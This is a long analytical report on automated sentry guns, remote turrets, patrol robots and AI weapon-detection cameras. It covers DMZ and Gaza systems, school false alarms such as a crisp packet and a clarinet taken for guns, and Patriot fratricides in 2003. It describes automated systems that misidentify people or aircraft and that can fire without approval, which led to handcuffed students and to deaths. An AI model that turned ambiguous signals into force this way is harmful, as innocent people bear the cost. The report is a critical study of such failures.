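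But prospective customers reportedly worried that the gun would make mistakes, and asked for safeguards. DODAAM responded with three settings, which match the three arrangements in the airsoft building. Under prior approval, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a manual command to shoot. The other two settings are supervision with veto and a fully automatic mode that nobody supervises in real time. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen prior approval.

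This is useful evidence that buyers who were offered an automatic gun preferred one that needed their approval to fire, but it is weaker evidence of how they use it. SIPRI took the statement from a 2015 news article in which a seller described how its customers had configured their weapons. A customer who had switched to the automatic setting would have had little reason to tell the press, or perhaps even DODAAM. StrategyPage adds that DODAAM can modify most of the safety features at a customer's request to allow software-controlled fire. It is unclear whether a Super aEgis II has ever shot someone in automatic mode.

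The gun's published ranges show how much time an operator would have. By day, it can reportedly detect a person at 3,000 metres and warn him by loudspeaker at that distance. StrategyPage puts its accurate range at 2,000 metres. Someone walking straight towards it at 5 kilometres an hour would therefore come within accurate range about 12 minutes after the cameras detect him. At night, when detection falls to 2,200 metres, he would take about two and a half minutes. Either is enough time for an operator to look at a picture and ask a colleague. Operators also have reason to look because, according to StrategyPage, most of the "intruders" in the DMZ are animals.

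Velez-Green's case for letting a gun fire without an operator's command assumes waves of attackers crossing at several points at once, or a sniper who will be gone in a second. If one operator controls several guns and must authorise each shot, the attackers may overrun the line before she can respond everywhere. The argument is reasonable for an invasion, but a sentry gun spends nearly all its time watching lone walkers and deer, and a setting chosen for an invasion also applies to them.

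Velez-Green also concedes that a veto does little to protect the first person the gun wrongly selects. An operator can shut the gun off remotely or with a switch on the machine, but she will probably not foresee the error and so will stop the gun only after it has fired. He would therefore allow such guns only where anyone in range is presumably a combatant, which makes who actually walks across the DMZ more important than the kill switch.

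The opposite fault occurred in May 2020, after four bullets from a North Korean machine gun hit a South Korean guard post, apparently by accident. According to StrategyPage, soldiers ordered a Super aEgis II to return fire, and it did not shoot. South Korea blamed an unspecified "system problem". StrategyPage speculates that the sensors may have found nobody to aim at. If so, the gun needed both a person's order and a target found by its software before it could fire. StrategyPage and SIPRI disagree about where these guns are deployed. StrategyPage reports that the South Korean army bought most of them for the DMZ, whereas SIPRI lists buyers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use them to guard air bases and other sites.

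### Remote guns on the Gaza fence

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, built Sentry Tech for the boundary with Gaza. *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007), from the Jewish news agency JTA, shows how easily descriptions of such weapons diverge. It first says that automatic sensors "would shoot anything" entering a 60-kilometre stretch of border, then a few lines later that the sensors only detect and a remote operator can authorise the shot.

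In later reports, a person fires the gun. In Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* (2008), soldiers in an operations room watch the fence through a camera and shoot at the push of a button. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes unmanned armoured towers with cameras that see at night and a radar for fog. When the system detects an intruder, a soldier in the control centre opens the top of the tower and brings out the machine gun. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* says that observers in a command centre activate the guns. Harris (2016), who visited the fence for American public radio, found soldiers in an observation room controlling a camera and a machine gun.

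*Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*, an article in The National, describes operators, women of 19 and 20, who identify anyone suspicious approaching the fence and shoot with a joystick if an officer authorises it. In this account, the most the machine does on its own is raise an alert; an officer must authorise any shot and an operator must fire it. However, an officer who sees the same few seconds of video as the operator may well share her mistake. The operators do not seem to check the officers either. The National cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that none of them had failed to shoot a person whom the army had labelled "incriminated".

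SIPRI reports that an operator can warn a person over the tower's audio link. StrategyPage's *Israel And The Bodyguard Of Electronics* (2015) reports that soldiers can also use the gun to scare off people who are planting explosives or cutting quickly through the fence, and to kill them if that does not work. Gunfire is a poor way to find out what someone intends, because a person who drops flat in terror may look the same on the screen as one who is taking cover to continue.

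The army promised in 2008 that the system would help it tell militants from civilians. Accounts of the results differ. *FemBots Roam The Desert* reports dozens of dead "terrorists". The National cites Israeli media for a similar number, but notes that the army would not give a total and that critics had accused the army of firing on civilians who entered an unmarked strip up to 300 metres deep inside the fence. As in the DMZ, being in the strip counts as evidence of hostility, but the strength of that evidence depends on who else has a reason to be there.

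*FemBots Roam The Desert* also mentions that the soldiers who watch the screens work four-hour shifts because the job wears them down. Israeli firms developed armed patrol vehicles for ground that the towers do not cover. One of these, the AvantGuard, followed planned routes by itself and used pattern recognition to spot people in places they should not be. Two operators were meant to control a dozen or more vehicles. If eight vehicles found someone at once, each operator would have four decisions to make.

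New remotely operated guns reportedly appeared in Gaza in June 2026. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) describes 23 cranes carrying such machine guns, citing human rights groups and journalists in Gaza. According to the article, Unicef said that one had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. The article, published by the left-wing outlet Novara Media, includes no response from the Israeli army and does not identify the guns as Sentry Tech. If the reports are accurate, human operators were involved in the shootings, and prior approval did not prevent them.

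### Tear gas from a tower

In 2022 the Israeli army put twin turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Arub refugee camp in the occupied West Bank, and others in the city of Hebron. They fire less-lethal munitions, including tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes software that tracks people while a soldier inside the tower selects one and presses a button. The system fires only after calculating the effects of distance, wind and velocity. Michal Mor, chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a person always chooses both the target and the munition. The soldier therefore decides whether to shoot, and the system calculates only whether the shot will land where he wants it.

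OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a different account, in which the system "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The entry carries a label marking its text as AI-generated and a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The interview with the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, is better evidence of whether the system fires autonomously, even though the company has an interest in the answer. If the entry is wrong, the error is easy to make, because the turret does track people autonomously and does fire.

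Residents of Al-Arub told the Associated Press that the turrets shoot without warning. One student said they were faster than the soldiers. These accounts are compatible with Mor's, because requiring a soldier to select the target and approve the shot does not guarantee a spoken challenge first. Without that challenge, the person below loses the chance to explain himself or walk away.

How much accurate aim limits harm depends on the munition. Mor argued that accurate shots limit harm to bystanders, and the army said that soldiers can aim at less sensitive parts of the body. That may be true of sponge-tipped bullets, although a spokeswoman for the Israeli rights group B'Tselem warned that these can kill. It can hardly be true of tear gas, which drifts. Residents described a hillside repeatedly drenched in it, and a shopkeeper said that people had learned not to open a door or a window. A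 human who selects one stone-thrower as a target has not approved exposing people in nearby shops to the gas.

### A gun designed for drones

Bullfrog is an American robotic mount that aims a standard M240 machine gun. TechSpot reports that the US Marine Corps has awarded its maker, Allen Control Systems, an initial prototype contract worth $6.2 million and intends to use the gun on light vehicles against drones. The mount detects, identifies and tracks a target on its own, then presents it to an operator, who approves the fire. This is prior approval, and the highest automatic response is again an alert, but the system has done much more than a fence camera by then because the gun is already tracking the target when the operator sees it.

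TechSpot considers this human check weak because the operator may have to decide under pressure, relying largely on information from the software. How weak it is depends on the target. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the gun's 800-metre effective range in about 29 seconds, while a person on foot would need nearly ten minutes. The harm from an error differs too. A wrongful shot at a drone usually destroys a machine, and many armies would accept a good number of these mistakes for each attack they stop.

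Company footage shows Bullfrog switching from aerial targets to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no safeguard in the software to stop it selecting people, though a promotional video is weak evidence of what the software lacks. If the Marines used Bullfrog to guard a camp, the operator would have the same button, but a person is far easier to misjudge than an aerial target and far worse to hit by mistake. The gun also fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so a single approval can release many bullets before the operator can change her mind. US military policy requires that weapons allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and in TechSpot's view Bullfrog appears to comply because a person authorises each shot.

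### Knightscope's seven levels

Knightscope, an American company that makes unarmed security robots, publishes its own response ladder. It announced the current version for a trade fair in Atlanta in September 2026, under the name ASF-7. Its best-known machine, the K5, patrols car parks and campuses at walking pace with cameras, a thermal sensor, a number-plate reader, loudspeakers and strobe lights. The levels run from the robot to the police:

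| Knightscope's level | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots and fixed cameras detect an event | Machine |
| 2 | Software sorts alerts and closes routine ones | Machine |
| 3 | Robots move towards the event and play voice warnings | Machine |
| 4 | An analyst checks the event, can talk to the person and coordinates dispatch | Remote staff |
| 5 | A supervisor assesses the risk and decides on escalation | Remote staff |
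| 6 | A guard responds on site | Guard, armed or unarmed |
| 7 | Police become involved | Police |

The company's stated design therefore leaves recording, alerting and challenging to the machine, and reserves everything more forceful for people. On the ladder in this report, a system alerts a person before it challenges anyone, but Knightscope's robots can issue the spoken warning at level 3, before the analyst at level 4 has looked at the scene. For a visitor who has lost his car, the consequence is probably a moment's embarrassment. But the warning also changes what the analyst then sees, because a man who hurries away from the robot may be a thief or may dislike being challenged by a machine.

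At Level 2, the software automatically decides which events no human will examine. Knightscope claims that 90% of alerts from older security systems are noise and that its software filters the noise out. The company's page does not give the number of real incidents the filter closes along with the false ones. The invented camera at the gate produced about 3,650 false alarms and 35 true ones a year. A filter that closed nine in ten of those alarms could keep all 35 true ones or, if it chose at random, lose about 31 of them, and the 90% claim is consistent with either result. Knightscope also promises a timestamped, exportable log of every decision by its software, which a customer could use to draw a sample of closed alerts and have someone watch the video.

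At level 7, police become involved "when the legal threshold is met". According to the page, supervisors have the authority to escalate, so a supervisor presumably decides when it is met. The page does not specify how sure she must be, which was the number that mattered in the last section's arithmetic. Knightscope still lists Signals, the software meant to connect the robots, the filter and the remote staff, as under development, along with a faster robot called the K7.

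The factory humanoid of Canh and colleagues has the same ceiling as Knightscope's robots.

### How far each system goes alone

The table gives the most forceful response each system can make without a person's approval, according to its maker, its operator or the source named. A system has two rows where accounts or settings differ.

| System | Highest automatic rung | Who approves the next step | Source |
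|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1, on Samsung's account | Alert a person | Operator, with a commander present | SIPRI |
| SGR-A1, on the rival account | Lethal force | Nobody; an operator can switch it off | Velez-Green |
| Super aEgis II, locked | Alert, possibly a spoken challenge | Operator with a password | SIPRI |
| Super aEgis II, automatic | Lethal force | Nobody at the time | SIPRI |
| Sentry Tech | Alert a person | Officer; a soldier then fires | The National |
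| West Bank turrets | Record (tracks people) | Soldier in the tower | Los Angeles Times |
| Bullfrog | Alert a person | Operator | TechSpot |
| Knightscope robots | Challenge aloud | Analyst, then supervisor | Knightscope |

Apart from the two rows for lethal force, the unarmed robots have the most freedom, so the label "autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. Knightscope uses it for machines that cannot hurt anyone directly. Samsung preferred "remote controlled" for its product, which carries a machine gun.

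### Settings that move

Each row describes a configuration, which owners and makers can change without building a new machine. According to The National, the Israeli army introduced Sentry Tech for surveillance and only later allowed its operators to open fire. The towers would have ranked at the bottom of the ladder in their first months, but within about two years they were at the top.

The software's criteria for a target can also change. SIPRI reports that DODAAM was working on an update that would let the Super aEgis II tell friend from enemy by uniform. This might reduce errors on a battlefield where everyone wears a uniform. But a customer might also decide that the gun no longer needs a password, which would put a refugee in a stolen army coat in more danger than before.

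The owner can also change what the weapon fires. In 2022 the Israeli army said the West Bank turrets were in a test phase and limited to crowd-control munitions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. But he thought that without international rules such systems would eventually carry deadly weapons. Bullfrog already comes in variants for heavier guns, including a .50-calibre machine gun and a minigun. The operator's approval can work the same way on every variant, but a mistaken approval does more damage with a heavier gun.

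## Incidents with robots, drones and AI cameras in civilian places

Knightscope leaves the decision to involve the police to a human supervisor. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have a similar rule for their gun-detecting cameras. Safety staff review every alert and call the police only if they think the threat is real. On 20 October 2025 they reviewed an alert from Kenwood High School, saw no threat and cancelled it. Seventeen minutes later police arrived anyway, and officers with drawn guns handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps.

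### Kenwood High School

The school's cameras run Omnilert, software from a company in Virginia that searches video for objects resembling firearms. That evening Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside for a lift home after football practice, and the software flagged something in Allen's hand. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports a claim from a later lawsuit that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it to school officials and the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

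| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative look at it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

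The reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes, but the principal did not know this. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner described its report in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone can overlook the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had searched the grounds and found them safe.

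Under the district's rules, principals receive alerts for information, and only the safety office passes them to the police. But nothing enforced this rule, and cancelling the alert in Omnilert did not prevent the principal from making a call. The call that reached the precinct described a person with a weapon, with no indication that this was a computer's guess or that three people had already rejected it.

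*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account of the stop, which no court has yet tested. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert", so at least some of them seem to have known where the report came from. Another thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem". A frightened boy might well have run, and the officers could have taken that as confirmation of the alert. Allen's grandfather said that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

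The inspector general concluded that the software had mistakenly detected a gun because of the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. If the hand was the main cause, training the software on more pictures of crisp packets would not help much, because a phone held the same way could set it off too.

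The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and takes no account of race or gender. Allen is black, and his grandfather was not persuaded. He asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Examining the software cannot answer that, because it is a question about the principal. Even for the software, the finding would be more convincing with a count of false alarms by race.

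Matthews also reports that, across the whole district, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags warranted a call. The lawsuit overstates the problem when it describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. But when a principal calls the police about an alert that the safety office has not confirmed, the object will nearly always be harmless.

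School officials first said that Omnilert had worked as intended. They later accepted the inspector general's recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Investigators could not verify the original training because the district produced no attendance logs. The investigators also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

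The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They want damages and a ban on the system until the district has better checks and training. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), an Omnilert spokesman apologised and said that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The company is right that the reviewers did their job. But the inspector general found that the way the alert appeared on a phone could contribute to such a mistake, and the alert's appearance is partly a matter of product design. The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools.

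### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after Kenwood, a similar system flagged a boy in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to the police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Staff at ZeroEyes, the company that runs the system, check images before an alert goes out, and this time the reviewers agreed with the software. The alert went to the police, and the school went into lockdown.

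The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) describes how an officer searched classrooms for a man with a rifle and found nobody. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the weapon might be a band instrument. He found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding. The boy was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day, and said he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet. The police took no further action.

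Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error. He thought the image strongly resembled a gunman about to attack, and that it was better to send the police than not to. The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. The principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although nothing in the police report suggests that the boy was pretending.

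Alaimo's defence is partly reasonable, since a missed gunman can do far more harm than a needless call. But he also said that school and police chiefs want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". That sets the threshold for summoning armed police about as low as it can go, and gives almost no weight to the risk that an officer looking for a gunman might harm a boy carrying a clarinet.

The human check may also have added little. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told the Post that a reviewer will err towards "weapon" if a computer has already reported a gun and seconds may matter. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) supports him on both points. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so reviewers know that every image they see has already been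 flagged. The process from image to dispatch of officers reportedly takes less than five seconds.

ZeroEyes hires former soldiers and police officers for this work because they are good at recognising guns, but they are less likely to know a school's calendar. Camouflage is very weak evidence of an attack on a dress-up day, and a teacher at the school could have told them so. A closer look at footage the school already had was enough to raise the doubt.

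### Fireworks in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire in cities, so its alerts send police to the site of a loud noise without the picture that a camera alert provides. According to Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA, 2024), three officers in a marked car answered a ShotSpotter alert on the city's South Side on 25 January 2024. They saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired towards the boy but did not hit him. Investigators later established that the bang came from fireworks. No one had used a gun against the officers, and no weapon was recovered.

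ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024) puts the alert at about 11:30 pm. Video shows the boy lighting fireworks as police approached, and an officer yelling "shots fired". Police first claimed they had shot at a man who fired on them, according to Hochhauser, a legal intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants cities to drop ShotSpotter.

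The original alert was probably wrong as well, since Chicago Tribune's *With ShotSpotter staying in Chicago for the time being, dispute continues* (2024) reports that the system had likely detected fireworks. The officer had two apparent signs of gunfire, the alert and the bang, but if the boy's fireworks caused both, the bang did not independently confirm the alert. An officer who arrives expecting a gunman will naturally treat it as confirmation anyway.

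The Tribune compares this with a night in May 2023, when ShotSpotter correctly detected more than half a dozen shots. Officers took more than half an hour to arrive and found Areanah Preston, a 24-year-old police officer, fatally shot on her front lawn. Police value the system because it can alert them when nobody dials 911, but a correct alert helps little if nobody is free to respond. Chicago's mayor, who had campaigned against ShotSpotter, announced in February 2024 that the city would stop using it later that year. COPA was still investigating at the end of that month whether the officer was justified in firing, and it is unclear if it ever reached a ruling.

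### Emergencies that the systems missed

Omnilert was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The software raised no alert before the shooting. According to Undark, the company said the shooter did not show the weapon in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". Omnilert has since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras, which suggests that some cameras at Antioch were not running it.

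Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, who said the software had not failed to recognise the gun because the gun was never visible. An engineer would retrain a classifier that overlooked a visible gun, but would need more cameras or a different kind of sensor to detect one out of view. The distinction matters less to a parent who read that the product could find a weapon "before a shot is fired". That is one of the marketing claims cited in a lawsuit that a wounded student filed in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert did not adequately disclose its system's limits. No court has ruled on the allegation. Even an alert within five seconds of the first shot would have left only 12 seconds to act.

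In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through scanners made by Evolv and later stabbed a classmate. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. Under a 2024 settlement, Evolv may no longer make unsupported claims about its products and had to let schools cancel their contracts. Utica's high school went back to traditional metal detectors.

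In 2019 a fight broke out in a park in Huntington Park, California, and a bystander, Cogo Guebara, ran to a Knightscope K5 patrol robot and pushed its emergency alert button, but no help came. According to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 77*, the robot told her to go away and then rolled off playing a song. The fight left one woman injured. The database lists the fault as unknown, so the cause might have been the button, the connection or whoever should have answered. A pressed emergency button is about the clearest signal a patrol robot can receive, and better image recognition would not have helped.

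### Patrol robots

Other mishaps with patrol robots have had little to do with escalation. In 2016 a Knightscope robot rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* quotes the company, which apologised for a "freakish accident" and said the robot had veered to avoid the boy, who ran backwards into it. Nothing suggests that the robot took him for a threat, so this was a collision rather than a use of force. The next year another Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington.

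There appears to be no confirmed case of a civilian patrol robot using force against a person on its own. This is weak evidence that such robots would use force well, because most carry no weapon and their record is short. Proof News, a non-profit newsroom that published its findings with 404 Media, searched news articles and contacted contract holders. It found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

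The method probably misses robots at private sites that never made the news. Some contract holders did not reply, so the other eight deployments may not all still be running. An ended contract also does not mean that a robot did harm. Salem, Oregon, for example, stopped using three robots from another maker, Daxbot, after a three-month trial because it had no more money for them.

In May 2026, Dublin, Ohio, retired its Knightscope robot, "DubBot", in the best-known cancellation of the year. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out* reports that the robot produced no arrests, citations or police reports in ten months. The city said DubBot had not met operational needs. But arrest counts are a poor measure of a patrol robot, because one that deterred every thief would produce as few arrests as one that noticed nothing. The record also suggests that DubBot never sent the police after an innocent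 person.

A 2024 trial at San Antonio International Airport is more informative because it tested how a robot responded to an alarm. An airport spokesperson said the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded, and after a month the airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. Spoken orders from a robot soon lose their effect on people who have tested them and found that the robot does not enforce them. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered a man to leave the premises, and a video of him outwitting it spread online. He visited the robots often, and they later stopped shouting at him. Instead, they paused, turned towards him and moved on slowly.

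On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, during a possible weapons incident, and did not turn back when officers warned it to. Geo News (2026) quotes DoorDash's reply that the robot "stopped and waited safely". Officers would have the same difficulty with any robot, including a patrol robot, that cannot follow a shouted order.

### How an alert turns into an armed response

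At Kenwood, in Oviedo and in Chicago, the software only raised an alert. People made every decision to use force, and most of them lacked information that someone else in the chain had. The Baltimore County officers did not know about the cancellation, and ZeroEyes' reviewers probably did not know about the dress-up day. The descriptions also became more alarming as people passed them on. In both Oviedo and Chicago, the police account described a boy as a man.

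The amount of harm depended heavily on when someone corrected the mistake. In Chula Vista, the drone operator corrected it before the officers reached the man. In Oviedo, it was corrected during the search. At Kenwood, three people had corrected it before anyone called the police, but this made no difference until the officers had already handcuffed the students. In Chicago, nobody had a picture to check, and the officer fired within moments of the bang.

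The response to each false alarm mattered more than the number of false alarms. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a detector that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how bodies and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the detector came nowhere near that. CurvePoint, the maker, blamed "environmental challenges" and stressed that Hempfield was a test site. The alerts went to staff, and there are no reports that anyone called the police. The school switched the detector off and will get a refund.

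### Which incidents reach the press

Press reports about gun-detecting cameras are good evidence of how an alert can lead to harm, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does. The headlines are mostly about false alarms in which a camera mistook a snack or a woodwind instrument for a gun. Baltimore County's staff received thousands of alerts in two years, and the one that became famous ended with students in handcuffs. The alerts that a reviewer cancelled without incident did not make the news.

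They also leave out successes, which tend to appear in companies' own figures. ZeroEyes told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but it gave Undark a figure of more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". A replica may still deserve a response, but the number of real guns is unknown. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a trade-press article, credits a system in one unnamed district with finding six real firearms. After Kenwood, a Baltimore County councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but he did not describe any of them.

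Some misses also go unrecorded, such as when a student carries a gun past the cameras but never fires it. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Baltimore County's figures, among the few that cover every alert in a district, became public because people complained and a state inspector investigated.

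## Investigations of automatic weapons that hit the wrong target

None of these civilian systems fired a weapon, so their record cannot show what happens when a machine misidentifies a target and fires. Air-defence weapons are a closer comparison. Armies and navies have had guns and missiles with automatic modes since about 1980, and military boards have formally investigated some of the accidents. Unlike patrol robots, these weapons search the sky in wartime for objects that may arrive within seconds, and trained soldiers run them. But they also turn an ambiguous signal into lethal force, and the inquiries had radar data and witnesses that newspapers rarely get.

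### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base and killed both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

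The Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. Patriot's software had classified the jet by its flight profile and a few other features. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

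The crew then checked whether the object was friendly. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a signal to an aircraft, and a device on board replies. The Tornado didn't reply. The board found that the battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. It also found a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board said the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if the power failure disabled every mode, they made no difference.

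A missing reply points to an enemy only if friendly aircraft reliably answer, and they did not. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The software had already used the missing reply to classify the object as a missile, so a crew that checked for a reply and took its absence as further evidence was counting the same fact twice.

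The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed the symbol, so to them waiting meant risking a direct hit on their own position. By the earlier arithmetic, delay was almost as harmful as a complete miss. Firing was reasonable given how much they trusted the symbol, though it deserved much less trust.

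The British summary uses "operating autonomously" to mean that the battery was largely cut off from headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked wider information about friendly aircraft.

It is less clear whether a person or the system fired the missile. The British summary says that the crew launched it, which suggests a human decision, but doesn't say which mode the battery was in. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, explains the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch (prior approval), while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (supervision with veto). The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol in Iraq "largely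 automatic", but that doesn't settle what happened at this battery.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement without negligence, and it attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew. The two findings are compatible, because the British board criticised the rules the crew had followed as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

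### An order to make the launchers ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot. This arrangement was in place on 2 April 2003, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier from central Iraq.

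There are two accounts of how US missiles shot down the Navy jet. One is Hawley's, and the other is the summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

| Question | CENTCOM's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What did the batteries detect? | The jet, which they took for an Iraqi missile | A false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference |
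| What did the command centre order? | The launch of two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
| What fired? | Not specified | The first available launcher, automatically |
| Why did it hit the jet? | The jet was the target | The interceptor's own seeker looked for a missile, found none, and found the jet |

In Hawley's version, the officer in charge wanted only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so taking the launchers off standby would fire a missile. The interlock worked as designed, but releasing it both readied the launchers and allowed the system to fire. A guard would make the same mistake by unlocking a drone's Taser "just in case" when the software's conditions for firing had already been met.

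According to CENTCOM, people knowingly ordered the launch because the evidence seemed to agree. One battery reported a missile, the command centre recorded it as a missile, and seconds later a second battery reported it too. Each report made everyone more confident in the others. This is the same problem as with the two cameras side by side, because if interference caused the track, it may have affected both radars. The operators were also hearing each other's conclusions, which made the problem worse.

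Hawley's version explains more. CENTCOM didn't explain in its summary how trained crews had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile, and a false track would account for the mistake. Hawley had also worked from the boards' documents when the Army asked his laboratory to study the accidents. But he had warned against the automatic mode since 1992, and his version supports that argument. The disagreement about the order may be partly about wording, since Hawley himself calls it "tantamount to an order to engage". He also writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, whereas CENTCOM announced that it would discipline nobody. Both can be true if a later review rejected the recommendation.

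### Two errors among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army found this 18% error rate unacceptable. Yet Patriot discriminated far better than the invented camera at the gate. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights in the period, so Patriot wrongly engaged about one flight in 20,500. Its likelihood ratio was therefore roughly 20,500, compared with 95 for the camera.

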